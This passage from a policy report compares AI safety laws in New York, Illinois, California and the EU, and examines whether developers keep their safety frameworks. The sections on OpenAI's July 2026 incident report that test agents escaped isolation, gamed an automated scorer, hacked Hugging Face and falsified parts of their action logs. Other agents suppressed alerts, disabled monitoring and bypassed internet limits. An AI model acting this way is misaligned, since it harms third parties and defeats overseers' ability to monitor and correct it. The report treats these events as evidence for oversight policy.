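New York's main addition is a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports and shares enforcement with the attorney general. It can approve federal laws or guidance as alternatives to the state's incident-reporting standards, but a developer does not need its approval to put a framework into use or release a model.

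Officials who read a framework will therefore be looking for grounds to enforce the law afterwards. New York's office could help them by making rules, since it may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It might, for example, define what counts as an adequate description of a threshold. Reviewers would then have a standard to compare frameworks with, which PHMSA's reviewers lacked. Creating an approval step by rule would be much harder, because New York's legislature did not include one and a developer would probably challenge it in court. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules under SB 53 only about which federal reporting standards may replace the state's own.

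### Illinois and the outside auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed version, which preceded the final text, copies California's ten subjects almost word for word and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

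The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions.

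An independent auditor will therefore regularly check whether staff followed the framework, which neither of the other two states requires. But the audit covers compliance with the statute, which sets no minimum standard for how safe a framework must be, so an auditor could report full compliance even if the framework is weak.

Illinois's law addresses only some of the conflicts of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat. It prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, so a lenient auditor can still expect more business.

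Illinois also has a requirement that looks like a licence. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contact people, so it helps officials find the company but contains little about its models. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day. The framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay matters more for the audit than for the framework, because California already makes the same companies publish a framework.

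### What the EU AI Office can do with a framework

The EU AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

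The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to write a safety framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements by other adequate means. The framework sets out when the company will test a model, which levels of risk it will accept, how it will reduce the rest and who in the company is responsible. Signatories must give the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. They also send the office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office should therefore see more of a company's framework than American officials do, though the European public may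 see less of it than the American public does.

A provider does not need the AI Office to accept its framework before bringing a model to market, but the office can act on the framework's contents. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. These measures can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

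Access to the model matters most for verification. Officials who can test a model can find out whether it helps someone make a weapon, rather than relying on the developer's written claim that it cannot. But this testing comes late, because the office would usually be trying to restrict a product that already has customers. Norway's offshore regulator had a similar problem with the Goliat platform once it was producing oil.

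The Commission used its new powers within weeks. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were its first regulatory move under the Act and followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

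*Article 91* gives the European Commission the legal basis to request information from companies. A company answering such a request describes itself, as Enbridge did in PHMSA's questionnaire, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer and can ask for the documents behind that answer.

Whether the office can check the answers depends on its staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found that the office's projected staffing and budget appeared inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about five people for each company that received a request, far more than PHMSA had for its spill plans. But the EU AI Office has to test models as well as read documents about them, and people with those skills can usually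 earn much more at the companies they would supervise.

### Voluntary federal arrangements

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a broader release. Agencies will use classified cybersecurity benchmarks to decide which models qualify. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

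The White House accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the government cannot enforce these commitments in court.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would require transparency and outside audits nationally but block state laws on AI development for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

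### Why lawmakers stopped short of approval

According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. California's legislature wanted to give the public and the government better information without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it made publishing a framework a legal duty and added penalties.

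The strongest reason not to require approval is that reviewers would have had no settled standard to apply. California's wildfire office made a similar argument about risk models, and frontier AI is even newer. If officials cannot say how reliable a test for dangerous capabilities should be, they will tend to check only that the framework mentions a test. Approval could also have given developers a defence after an accident. SB 53 avoids this by stating that its duties do not relieve anyone of obligations under other laws.

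Thousands of people can read a published framework, and some will find its faults, but even good standards alone would not let them make the company respond. An outside expert who asks how a developer chose its threshold may get no reply and, unlike a British assessor, cannot refuse to accept the plan.

The lack of a minimum standard seems more urgent than the lack of an approval step. If California added an approval step to SB 53 as it stands, reviewers could do little more than confirm that a framework covers ten subjects. Texas's camp laws do set a minimum standard, because they ban most cabins in floodplains regardless of what a camp writes in its plan.

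### California's verifiers and auditors

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that would give California more people able to judge AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the verification organisations as "super-auditors", who would assess whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. (The bill it analysed would have given the work to a new commission, but an existing agency now has it.)

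The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the application procedures and criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to finish its other preparatory work by 1 December 2027. The order cited recent cases in which AI agents had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies. Some of these cases went undetected for months.

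Newsom also told the agency to consult national experts on four possible changes to the law. Large developers might have to:

- host verification organisations inside their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations
- have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified
- build a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would keep testing
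- report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents

California had decided to certify verifiers, but developers did not yet have to let one check their safety frameworks.

### The November recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November and recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It applies the standards to "all AI companies", whereas *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, citing the Anadolu news agency) refers to major developers of advanced models. The scope matters because a rule written for companies with billions in revenue could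 overwhelm a firm of ten people.

Baseline standards would give the state grounds to call a framework inadequate even if the developer had followed it exactly. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and send regulators unredacted findings, which is more than Illinois officials receive.

The report also addresses auditors' dependence on developers. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would take the choice of auditor away from the firm, as the Gujarat experiment did. It also recommends that the state be able to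 revoke the licence of an auditor who is not independent or competent enough.

Other recommendations would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

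The proposed emergency power is the most far-reaching. According to UA.News, it would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut down their models.

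None of this would necessarily create an approval regime. Under the emergency power, the state would still have to show that a model was dangerous. Independent verification could work like approval if legislators required developers to pass it before releasing a model.

The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

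## Have frontier developers done what their safety frameworks say?

California's plan to have outsiders verify safety frameworks will work only if the frameworks contain promises that someone can check, developers keep those promises in place or change them openly, and their staff act on them. Researchers have scored what the frameworks contain and tracked how they change. There is less evidence about whether developers follow them, and most of it comes from a series of incidents in 2026.

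### What the documents promise

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. AI developers have had only a few years to develop their methods, while nuclear operators have had decades. Comparing the developers with each other is fairer. A company that matched the best of the twelve developers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

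The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices combined scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or have internal auditors check its work without any new science. Yet the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. For analysing risks, the best practices combined scored only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do this well.

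All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most had almost no process for finding kinds of risk that were not already on their lists. On loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Many said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

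Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, were applying a standard they had helped to set, because one of them had led the work proposing the risk management approach on which the criteria rest. They published their reasons for every score, so others can check them. But a score records only whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

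### How the promises change

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether companies told readers what they had changed in their frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

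For eight of the 12 revisions, the company had published some account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Zhu's strict measure counts a change as announced only if the account shows that the commitment changed and in which direction. By that measure, 64% of the changes went unannounced (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient measure also accepts an account that only points to the commitment or to the general type it belongs to, and by that measure 30% went unannounced.

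| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | Added | Unannounced (strict) | Unannounced (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0** | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| **Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0** | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| **OpenAI, beta to 2** | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| **Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0** | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| **Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1** | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
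| **Meta, 1.1 to 2** | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| **Microsoft, first version to 2026** | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| **Naver, 2024 to 2.0** | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| **xAI, four revisions** | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to 48% of all material changes when the 173 new commitments are included. Neither percentage shows whether a framework became weaker overall, because one deleted threshold can matter more than ten new paragraphs about governance.

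In an update that it said "sharpened" its capability levels, Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up research less specific. The old version referred to research accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates and compared the acceleration with "historical rates". A later auditor would find it harder to show that a model had crossed the new threshold.

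Companies were also less likely to announce that they had weakened a promise than that they had strengthened one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings went unannounced more often in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. If direction made no difference, at least seven of eight would show this pattern by chance about 3.5% of the time. Zhu notes that this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling. But the staff who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

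The main limitation is that Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude coded the changes first, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. To check reliability, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether the company had announced them was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. These models may also share blind spots with the first, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

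The strict finding looks fairly stable despite this disagreement. On the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the other models' codes, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The lenient figure is less stable. A late review lowered it a good deal by moving 84 changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate did fall, to 49%, when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

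Each company published its new text, so anyone could find the unannounced changes by comparing it with the old one. That takes work, though, and some companies replaced a file without changing its version number. California's SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes but not to list them. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

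### Anthropic's rewrite

The largest revision in the study came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under the earlier policy, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

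Zhu found that Anthropic's announcement explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. The reasoning behind the exception for competitors has some merit, because a company that stops alone delays a dangerous capability very little if a rival reaches it a month later. But the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise to pause when competition is close, which is when the promise is most useful. Outsiders would also struggle to tell how large a company's lead is. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards.

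The announcement was less informative about the details, omitting 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

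### What OpenAI had promised

Whether a company followed its framework depends on which version was in force and what that version required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by the harm they could enable. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and also during development for a model rated "Critical".

OpenAI's framework was already in dispute in February 2026, when the company released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described it as the first model to reach the High category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own framework. The claim is not an official finding, but it shows that outsiders can use a published framework to challenge a release even when no regulator has to approve it.

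OpenAI first rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity in September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The rule about safeguards during development therefore had not formally taken effect for any model's cyber capabilities in July, so OpenAI may have kept to the letter of that rule during that month's events.

However, California alleges that OpenAI gave the public broader assurances, saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. OpenAI's later technical report similarly describes running cybersecurity tests in environments meant to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could really do.

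### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in one of these tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions to complete a task.) OpenAI's report shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of unauthorized internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, and more warnings followed.

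| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| **5 July** | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and added restrictions |
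| **7 July** | No new finding | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| **19 July** | Suspicious internal activity | Investigated, then began containment the next day |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until six days after the attack ended. In its report, OpenAI says that the managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating, and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

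OpenAI's response to the warnings is stronger evidence that it broke a promise than the escape itself, which an unforeseen fault could have allowed even if the company had followed a sensible plan. Staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of a system meant to support the tests, yet the tests resumed two days later. To their credit, staff first repaired the faults they had found, but the agents found another. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

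OpenAI stresses that its released products run with protections it had switched off for these tests. But the assurances California quotes were about testing, so safe products would not show that OpenAI had kept those assurances. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the breach as much a failure of alignment (the agents pursued aims their developer did not want) as of security.

### An independent look inside

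OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the agents should have been isolated from each other. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

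Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

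This was much more access than regulators usually get. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the help of AI agents that they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI still controlled the limits of the investigation. It set the dates in scope, excluded its own response and planned fixes, and could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could not say whether staff had followed company policies when the warnings arrived. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood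 by their conclusions. Factory auditors in Gujarat faced a more direct version of this problem because they needed the factories' business.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

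OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

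The objection about being singled out has some merit. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places where they should not have been. Four nonprofits filed a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before the state sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that several of these companies were investigating large numbers of similar incidents. But similar problems at other companies do not rebut the claim that OpenAI ignored particular warnings.

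The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. The state says that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only from Hugging Face. In its report, OpenAI says that its own staff detected suspicious activity, connected it to the attack and informed Hugging Face. The discrepancy matters because a company that finds its own failures has at least some working monitoring.

The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its general law on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite SB 53, the state's AI safety law. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the "unlawful" business practices that the Unfair Competition Law covers, along with unfair and fraudulent ones.

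The general laws have some advantages for the state. It does not have to show that the attack meets SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It can also ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to take away profits from the alleged misconduct. But the state wants only $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Because the case rests on general laws, a court may rule for the state and say a lot about safe testing without deciding what counts as breaking a safety framework.

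### The pauses and the shelved release

Developers also stopped or delayed valuable work several times in 2026, which is evidence that safety commitments or concerns can affect what they do. The clearest case in which a company's conduct matched a published rule involves OpenAI's Astra. In August, OpenAI warned that the model might reach the Critical level. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. The framework probably required this step, or something close to it, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development.

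For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped some training of models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. It is less clear whether the framework required these steps, because they followed both the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra, and OpenAI could have met a general duty to have safeguards in other ways. The company said that the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

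Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its old pledge to pause cannot explain these steps, because the company had removed the pledge in February. Another part of its policy may have required them, but Anthropic seems more likely to have been responding to events. If so, a company can act cautiously without a binding promise, but nobody could have held Anthropic to taking these steps.

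In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause on all training, testing and other use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Astra already had its Critical rating, so the framework's rule for development applied. The rule gave OpenAI a reason to act but let the company decide how much to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to restart.

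Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is probably the best evidence in the companies' favour, because OpenAI seems to have held back a product over a test result. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a release at this level, and OpenAI may have concluded that it did not have them. But it could equally have been worried about ordinary product quality or another incident, and the report does not link the decision to a particular threshold.

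Most of these steps came after something had gone wrong. They show that the companies were willing to lose time and money once a danger was clear, which matters. They are weaker evidence that a framework would make a company stop before an accident, when the danger is still disputed.

### What outsiders still cannot see

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how serious most of these cases were, because the company counted them itself and has not published the full list. The cases may range from a blocked attempt to open a web page to another break-in.

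California has had trouble finding out too. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated. If the state's account is right, the attorney general, despite having subpoena power, knows less about these incidents than the three researchers OpenAI invited in.

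Outsiders also know little about models that companies never release. The model that drove most of the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to sell. Customers and academics can test a released model and compare the results with the company's claims, but they cannot do this with an internal prototype.

The causes of the behaviour are also uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks investigators should answer, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the planned repairs would address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until someone completes one, the public can rely only on OpenAI's assurance that its repairs address the right problem.

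The developer with the fewest reported incidents may not be the safest, just as the workplace with the lowest injury figures may not be. Even a developer's own records may be incomplete. According to the Associated Press's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

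## How do a frontier developer's incentives differ from a small operator's?

OpenAI's staff had the expertise to repair faults in their systems before the Hugging Face attack. An attentive official could have seen that Camp Mystic's one-page plan was bad, but a frontier developer can write a much better plan and still leave the regulator unable to tell whether its tests show what the developer claims.

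### Knowledge, speed and influence

A camp owner may know his stretch of river better than any official, but the state can hire people who know more than he does about evacuating children. Texas did so in 2026, and its reviewers found gaps in every plan. With frontier AI, most of the people who know how to test models for dangerous capabilities work for the companies that build those models, so officials have to rely on the developer to interpret the results.

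Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accepted this dependence but wanted to limit it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested, they recommended using the industry's expertise while independently verifying its safety claims, an approach they called "trust but verify". They also warned that early policy choices can be hard to reverse. This gives an advantage to whoever helps to make them. California's SB 53 mostly made it a legal duty to publish a document that the leading developers already published. Small operators can influence rules too, as Texas camps did when they sued over a requirement for fibre-optic internet, but the camps were objecting to a rule that someone else had written.

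Developers also gain more from speed than small operators do. A camp that opens two weeks late loses part of one season, and its rivals can take only as many extra campers as they have beds for. If a developer releases a model that late, it may lose business customers, who then build their products around a competitor's model. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for loosening its promise to pause.

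Neither kind of firm would bear all the harm it could cause. Camp Mystic's owners shared the risk, and one of them died in the flood, but a family business cannot pay full compensation for 27 other deaths. A frontier developer has far more money, but it could also cause far more harm, including to people who never used its products. If a cyberattack did $500 billion of damage and the developer could pay $50 billion, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost.

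The regulator's strongest sanction also differs. Texas can refuse a camp a licence, which keeps it closed for the whole season. California can fine a developer but cannot refuse it permission to operate. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model, but using that power on an American company carries political risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that enforcement could worsen already tense relations between the European Commission and the large American developers.

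### German banks and their approved risk models

Banks show what can happen when an expert firm measures its own risk and a regulator approves the method. A bank has to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less. Under the Basel II international rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for the loan.

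The bank's supervisor had to approve each model first. Supervisors withheld approval until the bank satisfied them that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. The review was demanding, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the delays in this process to test whether the banks' estimates were honest. Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45 chose to use their own models, and these held about half of the loans. Each of the 45 moved its loans to the new system in stages as supervisors approved its models. For several years, therefore, two banks might lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting in the next year, when only one bank's estimate determined how much capital that bank needed.

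For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. At the median estimate, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. Between 2008 and 2012, estimates under approved models averaged 1.8%, but 2.1% to 3.0% of borrowers defaulted each year. A recession alone can't explain this, because the same banks' estimates for loans whose models were still awaiting approval were about right or slightly too cautious. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the rules had used actual default rates. That figure covers only the part of the loans not backed by collateral.

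The next table groups the loans under approved models by the banks' own estimates. The last two columns give capital as a percentage of the unsecured loan.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual default rate divided by estimate | Capital required using the estimates | Capital required using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | Almost 10 | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| **0.1% to 0.4%** | 4.5 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
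| **0.4% to 1.1%** | 2.7 | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| **Above 1.1%** | 1.2 | 13.5% | 14.3% |

The gap was widest for the loans that the banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimated risk saves the most capital. Honest mistakes could explain some of this pattern, since a loan is more likely to end up in the safest group if the bank happened to underestimate its risk. The comparison of two banks lending to the same company does not have this problem.

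Other evidence suggests that the banks knew more than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under approved models and 7.9% on the others, although the researchers had to infer these rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same borrower than better-capitalised banks did.

The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, so supervisors had not simply approved bad models. The banks also did not cut their existing estimates once a model was approved. The underestimates were worse on loans made after the reform, and Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable information that required judgment, such as doubts about a borrower's managers. A model could therefore be approved and then produce less accurate estimates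 because the bank now had a reason to give it more favourable information.

Behn and colleagues do not claim that the banks committed fraud, and they acknowledge other possible interpretations. Among the 45 banks, the larger ones underreported default risk less, perhaps because they had other ways to save capital. Underreporting was worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more for themselves, which suggests that the amount of discretion mattered.

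A frontier developer has a similar incentive when it tests its own model. A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities can let it use fewer safeguards and release the model earlier, much as a low default estimate let a bank hold less capital. The developer also chooses many of the tests and decides how hard to push the model to reveal what it can do. The German study does not show that AI developers understate their results. Researchers could check the banks' estimates because loans default every year, but an AI developer could underestimate the chance of a catastrophe for a long time before any event showed that it was wrong.

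### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer check much of the design on its behalf. Other countries also delegate this work, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. The manufacturer's engineers know the product better than officials do, and delegation was supposed to let the FAA concentrate on new or critical parts.

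In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines affected its stability, and had let the software act on a reading from a single sensor.

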